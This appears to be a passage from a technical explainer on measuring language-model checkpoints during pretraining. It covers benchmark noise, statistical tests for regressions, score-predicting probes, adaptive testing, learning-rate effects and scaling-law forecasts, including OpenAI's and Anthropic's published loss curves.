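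The main suite includes mathematics and coding problems for which the model must write out solutions. More attempts per problem give a steadier score but take longer, so for each benchmark the team chose the largest number of attempts that a model with 7 billion weights could finish on one chip in under 30 minutes. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, this was 32 attempts per problem. During development, the team's system ran and graded 17.2 million pieces of code written by models.

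The team reported pass@16 as well as pass@1 where there were enough attempts. During later reinforcement learning, the model makes 16 attempts at each task, and if all of them fail, there is usually nothing to reinforce. Pass@16 therefore gives an early, rough indication of how much the model could gain from reinforcement learning.

The team also removed benchmarks with a poor signal-to-noise ratio, whose scores vary too much between checkpoints to distinguish one model from another. To check whether improvements from mid-training would last, it briefly trained experimental checkpoints on example replies and then ran the tests meant for finished assistants. It also tried an adapted version of those tests directly on base models, without the benchmarks that needed a paid model judge. Disagreements with the main suite's results were mostly due to noise, so the team relied mainly on the main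 suite.

Four benchmarks were not used until release, one each for knowledge questions, code, mathematics and a broad mix of tasks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Ai2's previous models, recommends that all developers hold some tests back and declare which ones. In that report, gains on the tests used in development largely carried over to the held-out ones.

The Olmo 3 results for mathematics are less reassuring. On the main suite, the 7-billion-weight model scored 54.7, against 36.9 for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. On the held-out mathematics benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 23.7 and Llama 3.1 scored 24.1. Ettinger and colleagues had chosen and created training data to raise scores on two benchmarks in the main suite, so a larger lead there was to be expected. The held-out benchmark also contains different kinds of problems, which may explain part of the gap. But anyone who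 saw only the main suite would have expected Olmo 3 to be clearly better at mathematics in general.

A held-out test is also less useful if it resembles the tests used in development. The team used a benchmark called RULER to choose models for long inputs and kept a second benchmark, HELMET, as an independent check. One part of HELMET contains several of RULER's own tests, so a good result on that part adds little independent evidence.

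Ai2 released olmo-eval, its workbench for running suites like these, in June 2026. Engineers can create variants of a benchmark, such as one with three solved examples and one with none, without defining it again. The tool runs simple question-and-answer benchmarks directly by default, and sets up an isolated container only for benchmarks that need one, for example to run code the model has written. Harbor, an open framework for testing agents, runs everything in containers, which Ai2 considers slower and more expensive for simple benchmarks.

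If a benchmark already has its own testing program, engineers can wrap it in a thin layer of code instead of rewriting it. The tool stores all results and settings in one format, which makes it easier to compare checkpoints from different months. It reports each score with the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference engineers can reliably distinguish from noise.

### Predicting scores without writing answers

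Developers may be able to estimate scores on written answers without having the model write any. Liu and colleagues use a probe, a small network whose input is the numbers a model's layers compute while it processes a question. The probe estimates the probability that the model would answer correctly.

The researchers had one checkpoint of a base model answer thousands of questions eight times each, and recorded the share of correct answers to each question. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the checkpoint's internal activity. At later checkpoints, the model only has to read each test question once, and the average of the probe's predictions is the estimated score. The most accurate probe has one small layer for every layer of the model. Each probe layer combines the activity of the matching model layer with the output of the previous probe layer.

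The researchers scored the probe on how well it separates questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six benchmarks, the best design scored 0.79. Predictions from the model's loss on each question scored only 0.58, as did a simpler linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activity. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports better results with linear probes on mathematics and coding tasks, so how well these probes work may depend on the model and the task.

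A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.75 on the final pretraining checkpoint, about 1.2 million steps later. Probes for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 did about as well. Reusing probes matters because a developer would gain little if every checkpoint needed a new one.

For the 7-billion-weight base model, the probe cut the time per test from 47 minutes to 3. Preparing it took 8.4 hours, so it saves time overall from the twelfth test onwards. For the version that reasons at length, the tests ran 232 times faster, but preparation took about 115 hours. Multiple-choice tests scored by probability offer no comparable saving, because the model already reads each text only once.

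Developers can also save time by testing the model on a small sample of the questions. Liu and colleagues compared this method with the probe, allowing each the same total time over 50 tests, which was enough for a 2% sample. On MMLU, the probe's estimate was off by 1.6 percentage points and the sample's by 3.2. A developer willing to spend more time could use a larger sample or choose the questions adaptively, which might eliminate the probe's advantage.

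The probe performed worst on damaged models, which engineers most need to notice. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, its true average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the predicted score fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%. An alarm set for a ten-point drop would not have gone off. The probe still separated easy questions from hard ones almost as well as before, at 0.76, but it overestimated how many the model could still answer.

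A milder form of this problem appeared in an ordinary training run of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 8 billion weights. A probe trained at step 400,000 still ranked questions fairly well at the end of pretraining, but its average squared error had risen from 0.080 to 0.138. Engineers could correct the drift by occasionally running the full test and adjusting the probe to match, though this would take back some of the time saved. They would need those full tests anyway, because the probe reads only the question and cannot detect a fault that appears once the model starts to write.

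## Telling a real change in scores from noise

A model that answers 70% of 500 questions correctly would probably score a little higher or lower on 500 other questions of the same kind. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. In this example it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. The model's true ability, meaning its average score over all possible questions of this kind, probably lies within two standard errors of the measured score, so between 66% and 74%. If the next checkpoint scores 68%, an engineer can't tell from these two numbers whether the model has got worse.

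### False alarms

Engineers commonly treat a change as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. This works for a single benchmark, but a suite gives chance many opportunities. With 40 independent benchmarks and a model that hasn't changed at all, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Each time the suite tests the model, it produces two false alarms on average. The invented run from the previous sections tests the model 300 times in 90 days, so its engineers would face about 600 false alarms, or nearly seven a day. Real benchmarks overlap, so false alarms come in clusters. This makes a test with no false alarms more likely than the formula implies, but it doesn't change the average number.

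The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of benchmarks. An engineer then reacts only to a change that chance would produce once in 800 times, and the probability of any false alarm falls back to about 5% per test. But a change must now exceed 3.2 standard errors instead of 2, so the engineer will miss more real declines. Another option is to keep the 5% rule and retest only the benchmarks that raise an alarm, using fresh questions. If engineers act only after a second alarm, the average number of false alarms per test drops from 2 to 0.1.

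The problem grows when engineers compare many checkpoints. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which testing every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons gave unstable rankings.

The standard error can also be too small. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, recalculated the error to account for such groups, using scores from Anthropic's models. It rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. According to *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual formulas also tend to understate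 the uncertainty dramatically when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, though they are fine for thousands.

### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

Suppose one checkpoint answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and a later one answers 335, a fall of 3 points. An engineer who treats the scores as two separate measurements has to combine their errors:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) ≈ 2.9 points.

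A fall of 3 points is then unremarkable. But both checkpoints answered the same questions and probably found mostly the same ones difficult. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each question. If the later checkpoint lost 30 questions that the earlier one had answered correctly and gained 15 others, the standard error of the difference is

√((30 + 15)/500 − 0.03²) / √500 = 0.0133,

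or 1.3 points. The fall is now 2.2 standard errors, which chance would produce only about 2.5% of the time. If the later checkpoint had instead lost 80 questions and gained 65, the two scores would be exactly the same, but the standard error would be 2.4 points and the fall could easily be chance. Engineers therefore need to keep the result for every question as well as the total.

Test scores contain two kinds of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study from Meta, measures separately. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Engineers can reduce prediction noise by averaging the model's results over several answers to each question, but only more questions reduce data noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two typical models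 with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also tried this on two real training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One run scored higher than the other throughout on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, but a paired one showed a gap of 1.7 standard errors, which chance would produce about 9% of the time. When Wang averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap grew to 3.5 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly once in 2,000 times.

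Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the wobble in a training curve contains no data noise, and a smooth curve doesn't prove that the score would hold up on other questions. The two curves were still a fair guide in these runs, because the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. An engineer checking whether a checkpoint has become worse at these 500 tasks needs to account only for prediction noise, and that may be enough for a fault alarm. To claim that the model has become worse at programming, the engineer must account for data noise too.

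*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies a similar idea to updates of finished models. A question on which the old and new versions agree can't change the difference between their scores, so an evaluator doesn't need to grade it. The method caught 651 of 660 deliberately introduced declines of at least 2 percentage points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 cases where the update did no harm. However, it had up to 5,000 test questions for each decision, far more than most coding or agent benchmarks contain.

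### The smallest change a test can find

A test that rarely gives false alarms may still miss real declines. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. That multiplier is the sum of 1.96, which sets the alarm threshold, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass the threshold 80% of the time. Ai2's workbench reports the minimum detectable effect with every score.

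In the paired example with a standard error of 1.33 points, the minimum detectable effect is 3.7 points. If a fault lowered the model's true ability by 3 points, the engineer would detect the drop about 60% of the time. With the stricter threshold for 40 benchmarks, the minimum detectable effect rises to 5.4 points. An unchanged score on a benchmark like this therefore doesn't rule out a modest decline in ability.

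Developers can calculate in advance how many questions they need. Miller's formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect, and z₁ and z₂ are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above. The term ω² is the variance of the true differences between the two models across questions. The other two terms are each model's prediction noise, σ², divided by K, the number of answers it gives to each question. If there is no prediction noise and ω² is 1/9, a plausible value, detecting a 3-point change takes 969 questions.

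On a small benchmark, collecting more answers per question helps up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because the data noise remains.

When a program scores a multiple-choice question by probability, it can give the model partial credit equal to the probability of the correct option. This removes prediction noise without repeated answers. Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by lowering a setting called the temperature so that the model always writes its most probable answer. The answers become repeatable, but a question the model had a 55% chance of getting right now counts as a full success, and one with a 45% chance counts as a full failure. In one of his examples, this triples the part of the variance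 that repeated answers cannot remove.

### Measuring a benchmark's signal and noise

A benchmark with many questions may still be a poor guide during training if its scores vary widely from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code for this problem in *Signal and Noise*. They give the number of models as 465 in their introduction and 375 in their abstract, with sizes from 60 million to 32 billion weights. Some of the models differ only in which of 25 datasets they were trained on.

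They define noise as the variation in one model's scores over its last n checkpoints:

noise = (standard deviation of the scores) / (mean score)

Signal is the spread between different models trained with a similar amount of computing:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / (mean score)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores across models divided by the typical variation in one model's score. If 25 models score between 40 and 50, and one model's score typically varies by half a point, the ratio is about 10/0.5 = 20. If it varies by 3 points, the ratio is only about 3.3.

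On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, scores varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion weights. A developer who compares two such models by their final checkpoints could easily see a one-point difference that was absent or reversed a few thousand training steps earlier.

Heineman and colleagues chose the final checkpoints because testing them takes little compute. To check whether variation between these checkpoints also reflects other sources of randomness, they trained 20 more models with one billion weights, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks that varied a lot across these runs also varied a lot between the final checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). If checkpoint scores vary independently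 and follow a bell curve, an estimate of the noise from only five checkpoints can easily be wrong by a factor of two, while one from 30 is usually within about a third of the true value.

The practical question is whether a benchmark leads developers to the right choice. Suppose a developer trains small models on several datasets and picks the dataset whose model scores best. Decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of datasets, a and b, for which

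sign(B(small model a) − B(small model b)) = sign(B(large model a) − B(large model b))

where B is the benchmark score. A value of 80% means that the small models put 80% of the pairs in the same order as the large ones, and tossing a coin would give 50%. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs.

Signal alone and noise alone had little relationship with decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626). Noise also mattered when a scaling law was used to predict a large model's score from smaller models. Benchmarks with more noise in the final checkpoints of a 13-billion-weight model tended to have larger prediction errors. This link was weaker (R² = 0.426), and some benchmarks with similar errors had quite different noise.

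### Three ways to reduce the noise

The most effective remedy was to replace the usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer. The decision accuracies below show how well results from models with 150 million weights predict the ranking of models with one billion weights. The forecast errors are for the 13-billion-weight model.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, % | Forecast error, % |
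|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 90.0 | 11.9 → 1.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 0.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77.0 → 83.7 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

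On the two mathematics benchmarks, the small models solved hardly any problems, so choosing a dataset by their usual scores was no better than chance. Bits per byte raised decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and lowered the forecast error on 73%, but it made forecasts much worse on SQuAD. Decision accuracy also uses the same measure for the small and large models, so high decision accuracy here means only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not the answers a large model will write.

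Heineman and colleagues also tried dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the whole test. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a model, keeping only six subtasks raised it by 5 points. A longer benchmark is therefore not always better. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may also point to faulty questions, since ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is rather weak evidence, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven.

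The third remedy is to average a model's scores over several late checkpoints instead of relying on the last one. This differs from the merging in the previous section, where engineers average the weights and test the resulting model once. Averaging the scores raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, though the gain on most individual benchmarks was below one point. Forecasts improved on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, only slightly more than chance would explain. The method was more clearly useful for comparing half-trained models, where a moving average of the scores predicted their final order better than a single checkpoint did at almost every step. It requires no extra tests, but a moving average reacts more slowly to a sudden fault, so engineers have a reason to chart the raw scores too.

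### Choosing questions to suit the checkpoint

Early in training, a model fails nearly all the difficult questions, and later it passes nearly all the easy ones. Running those questions takes time but reveals little about the model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a solution from computerised school tests, which give each pupil harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes.

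Their method assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information a question provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). If a is 1 and the difficulty matches the model's ability, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. For a question 3 units easier, P is 0.95 and the information is only 0.045, so it takes more than five such questions to learn as much.

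The program asks the most informative question, updates its estimate of θ and uses the new estimate to choose the next question. The final estimate replaces the percentage of correct answers as the model's score. Checkpoints can therefore answer different questions and still receive scores on the same scale.

Hofmann and colleagues used published results from 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. They then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. With 50 questions per benchmark, their measure of fluctuation between checkpoints fell from 19.1 with randomly chosen questions to 6.5 when they used these estimates. The average error in predicting a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill fell from 15.2 places to 8.8. With 500 questions, that error fell only from 9.1 places to 8.3.

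Estimating ability from randomly chosen questions was enough to improve the predicted ranks, but it did little to reduce the ups and downs in the curve, which were slightly worse with 500 questions. Adapting the questions made the curve smoother and nearly eliminated questions with a wrong answer key. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Strong models fail such questions as often as weak ones do, so the questions have low discrimination and are seldom chosen.

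The method can also show progress that no longer appears in the ordinary score. In the last 30% of one run, the percentage of correct answers on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, stayed roughly level while the estimated ability kept rising. The program can also stop early once its estimate is precise enough. In another run, it needed around 20 questions at the start and over 80 midway through.

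A developer of the most advanced models would benefit less. The method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 earlier models could answer, so it cannot tell which of those questions are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly. Adaptive tests also make it harder to compare two checkpoints question by question, because the checkpoints may have been given different questions.

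### Choosing the test setup

The way engineers put questions to a model and combine the results can also change which model looks best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two setups ranked six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. One setup had each model judge the answer texts one at a time and counted correct choices. The other listed the options with letters and measured the probability of the correct one. The setups also adjusted and averaged the scores differently. The two rankings disagreed on 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and the dataset that came first in one setup came last in the other.

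To find out which setups are more reliable, Qian and colleagues tested 26 models with 2 billion weights in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, and they tested 11 of its checkpoints. Across 80 tasks they varied eight aspects of the setup, including the number of solved examples, the wording of the prompt and the scoring rule. They then judged each setup by three criteria:

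- how steadily scores rise as training continues
- how far the best model's final score is above random guessing, relative to the noise over the last five checkpoints
- how little the ranking of the models changes from one checkpoint to the next

The scoring rule made the largest difference. When two setups differed only in their scoring rule, the one that used the probability of the correct answer won 93% of comparisons, averaged over the three criteria, while the one that counted correct answers won 6%. Five solved examples beat none in 70% of comparisons, and using several wordings of each prompt was better than using one. Judging the answer texts without listing the options won 76% of comparisons, while lettered options won 20%, which agrees with the earlier finding that small models have not yet learned the lettered format.

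The advantages were smaller for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Probability scoring won 63% of comparisons for these models, and the share won by counting correct answers rose to 37%. The share won by lettered options rose to 38%. A developer might therefore use probabilities early in a run and add ordinary accuracy once the model is clearly better than guessing, though three models are too few to show when to make the change.

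None of the three criteria can show that a setup measures the right thing. Scores on a benchmark of one narrow skill could rise steadily and rank models consistently without reflecting differences in the training data that matter later. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no independent evidence of which Norwegian dataset was best.

### Why a half-way score can be too low

Scores from the middle of a run also have a problem that better statistics cannot remove. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion weights on 20 billion or 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. Before testing mathematics, they briefly trained every model on 100,000 example answers.

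| Model | Average accuracy before the examples, % | Easiest MATH problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full run on 20 billion tokens | 46.43 | 17.85 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07 | 11.44 |
| Full run on 40 billion tokens | 49.38 | 17.96 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06 | 9.38 |

The checkpoints scored lower each time. Chance might explain the differences of about 0.3 points before the examples. The gaps in mathematics are much larger, but each comes from a single pair of models.

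Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over the whole run. A high rate lets the model learn quickly at first. But each batch of text also pushes the weights in a somewhat random direction, and at a high rate these pushes are large, so the weights keep jumping around a good solution. In the simplest mathematical model, with one weight and a bowl-shaped loss, the extra loss from this jumping is roughly proportional to the learning rate. When the rate falls towards zero, the weights settle and the scores rise.

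The full run on 20 billion tokens had finished lowering its learning rate, while the checkpoint was only an eighth of the way through its own schedule. Under the common cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate from its maximum to zero along half a cosine wave, the checkpoint's rate would still be at 96% of the maximum. At 40 billion tokens it would be at 85%. Qi and colleagues also note that the checkpoints missed later repetition of the data, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap is due to the learning rate alone.

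Comparing a half-finished run with a finished model trained on the same number of tokens could make a healthy run look like a failure, because the finished model's learning rate has already fallen. A checkpoint from an older run is a better comparison if its learning rate was at the same stage. Consecutive checkpoints of one run usually have similar enough learning rates to compare directly. Over longer periods, a rise in scores may come partly from the falling learning rate, and a developer who changed the training data at the same time could wrongly credit the new data.

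Developers can also get a fairer score by lowering the learning rate to zero on a copy of the checkpoint, as Ai2 did with its smaller Olmo 3 model. On the invented cluster, doing this with 2% of the planned training would cost about $1.4 million each time. That is too much for a routine test, but it may be worthwhile before deciding to abandon the run on day 45, when the developer still has $35 million to spend.

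## Comparing a run with a forecast made beforehand

A score of 80% midway through a run is a good sign if the developer expected 75% but a bad one if it expected 85%. Comparing a checkpoint with the previous one shows only whether the model is still improving, and SmolLM3 kept improving despite its bug. Hugging Face could compare that run with an older model's checkpoints. But a developer training a model far larger than any it has built before has no comparable checkpoints, so it has to forecast the scores from small models.

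### The two-step method

Engineers forecast a run's results with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of small models and extended to a large one. Scaling laws work best for the loss, which falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Benchmark accuracy is harder to forecast because it stays near the level of random guessing for small models, then climbs, then flattens out. Developers therefore often forecast a loss first and then convert it into accuracy.

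For the first step, they train a set of small models with different numbers of weights (N) and training tokens (D). They measure each model's task loss, meaning how badly it predicts the correct answers to one benchmark, and fit

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A computer finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited data. The two fractions are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data.

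For the second step, the engineers plot each small model's accuracy against its task loss and fit an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the accuracy from guessing, b + a is the highest accuracy the curve allows, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the curve rises.

Ai2 tested this method in 2024 with what it calls a model ladder. It used small models to forecast the benchmark scores of two larger ones, which had 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, and Ai2 trained each size on four different amounts of text. Training them all took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. On four of eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both larger models were within 2 points of the measured accuracy. On the other four, the forecasts were off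 by 6.9 points on average, and scores also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints. Meta used a similar method for its largest Llama 3 model, extrapolating from models trained with thousands of times less compute, and its forecast for ARC Challenge was slightly too low.

The invented run, with 200 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, shows how the numbers fit together. Suppose that small models give these formulas for a benchmark with four options per question, with N and D both in billions:

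L = 0.3 + 0.3/N^0.3 + 1.6/D^0.3
accuracy = 0.25 + 0.7 / (1 + e^(6(L − 0.7)))

| Model | Training tokens | Forecast task loss | Forecast accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 1.3 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.879 | 42.8 |
| Invented run, day 10 | 4.4 trillion | 0.490 | 79.5 |
| Invented run, day 30 | 13.3 trillion | 0.454 | 82.0 |
| Invented run, day 90 | 40 trillion | 0.428 | 83.6 |

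If the day-30 checkpoint scores 79.5%, it is only 2.5 points below the forecast, and its score may well still be rising. But a healthy model would have reached 79.5% on day 10, so the developer has lost the value of 20 days of training, or $15 million.

The formulas in this example were fitted to small models that had finished training, so they describe models whose learning rate has fallen to zero. To make a fair comparison in mid-run, engineers can train a copy of the checkpoint while lowering its learning rate to zero, or fit the formulas to small-model checkpoints from the same stage of their schedules.

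The small models also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were more sensitive to these settings, with 7.9% of combinations coming close to the best result at 4 million weights, against 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes its models too little, the results of the smallest will therefore tend to suffer most, the fitted curve will fall too steeply, and a healthy large run may seem to fall short. *Small-Scale Experiments* warns that even with good tuning, small errors compound when engineers extend the curve, and its largest model was about 750 times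 smaller than the invented model.

### From the GPT-4 forecast to OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its technical report of March 2023, engineers fitted a formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted its final loss on internal code with high accuracy. They made the prediction shortly after the run began and used no results from it. They also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

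In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the measured losses of their models over several years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argues there that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is another name for the average loss per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

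*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the nonprofit evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and by about 17% a year since then.

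*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although nearly three years separate them. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) supports this. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, respectively.

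The steep fall in 2026 is open to some doubt, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test text is small. Even if the fall is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is OpenAI catching up.

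Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve, published in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

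Both companies chart loss against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute, which an outsider would need to fit a scaling law. A model that used far more compute should have a much lower loss, so OpenAI's engineers may or may not have forecast the sharp drop. Public evidence about forecasts for specific runs therefore still comes mostly from older models and from open developers such as Ai2.

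### Why forecasts of task scores fail

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose a harder benchmark has the same task losses as the one in the table, but k is 12 and L₀ is 0.45. Every model on a ladder like Ai2's would then score within half a point of guessing, while the finished large model would score 65%. Engineers could not have forecast this, because the small models' scores contain almost no information about where the curve begins to rise.

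Wei and colleagues drew attention to what researchers call emergent abilities in 2022 by describing tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size. On some other tasks, scores fall as models grow, or fall and then recover. The GPT-4 report includes a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Exceptions to predictable scaling appear to be common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

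The choice of validation text can also change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Small differences in the test setup also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices.

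### What developers can do about it

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in scores often come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the program accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right 80% of the time, it gives a correct answer about 11% of the time. At 90% per token this rises to 35%, and at 95% to 60%, so gradual improvement per token can produce a sharp rise in the score. This is one reason to forecast bits per byte or another measure that gives partial credit.

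Smoother measures only partly solve the problem, because developers usually want to know which answer the model will give. In the earlier question about the organ that pumps blood, even a perfect forecast of the probability of "heart" isn't enough to predict when the model will start to choose it, since the probability of "liver" also changes during training. Lourie, Hu and Cho also cite work on tasks that remain "stubbornly emergent" whatever the measure.

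A second reply is that loss predicts ability much better if the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier research in which models trained on the same data had the same abilities at the same loss, even when they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. This helps a developer that trains its ladder of small models on the same data mixture as the large model, but it helps less when the developer changes the mixture partway through or compares its model with a competitor's.

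The 39% figure also matters less for detecting faults than for forecasting dangerous abilities. To detect a fault, engineers need only some benchmarks that scale predictably, and 18 would be plenty. They can check in advance that these benchmarks are predictable by forecasting the scores of a medium-sized model and then training it. But a developer worried about a dangerous ability needs a forecast for that particular ability, which may be one of the unpredictable ones. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, raises this objection to OpenAI's chart, saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

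Forecasts based on loss also go out of date as post-training improves. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, so it probably doesn't depend on newer models having trained on more code. A developer that used a year-old formula to predict a finished model's index score from its pretraining loss would underestimate the score by about 7 points.

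### Responding to a gap

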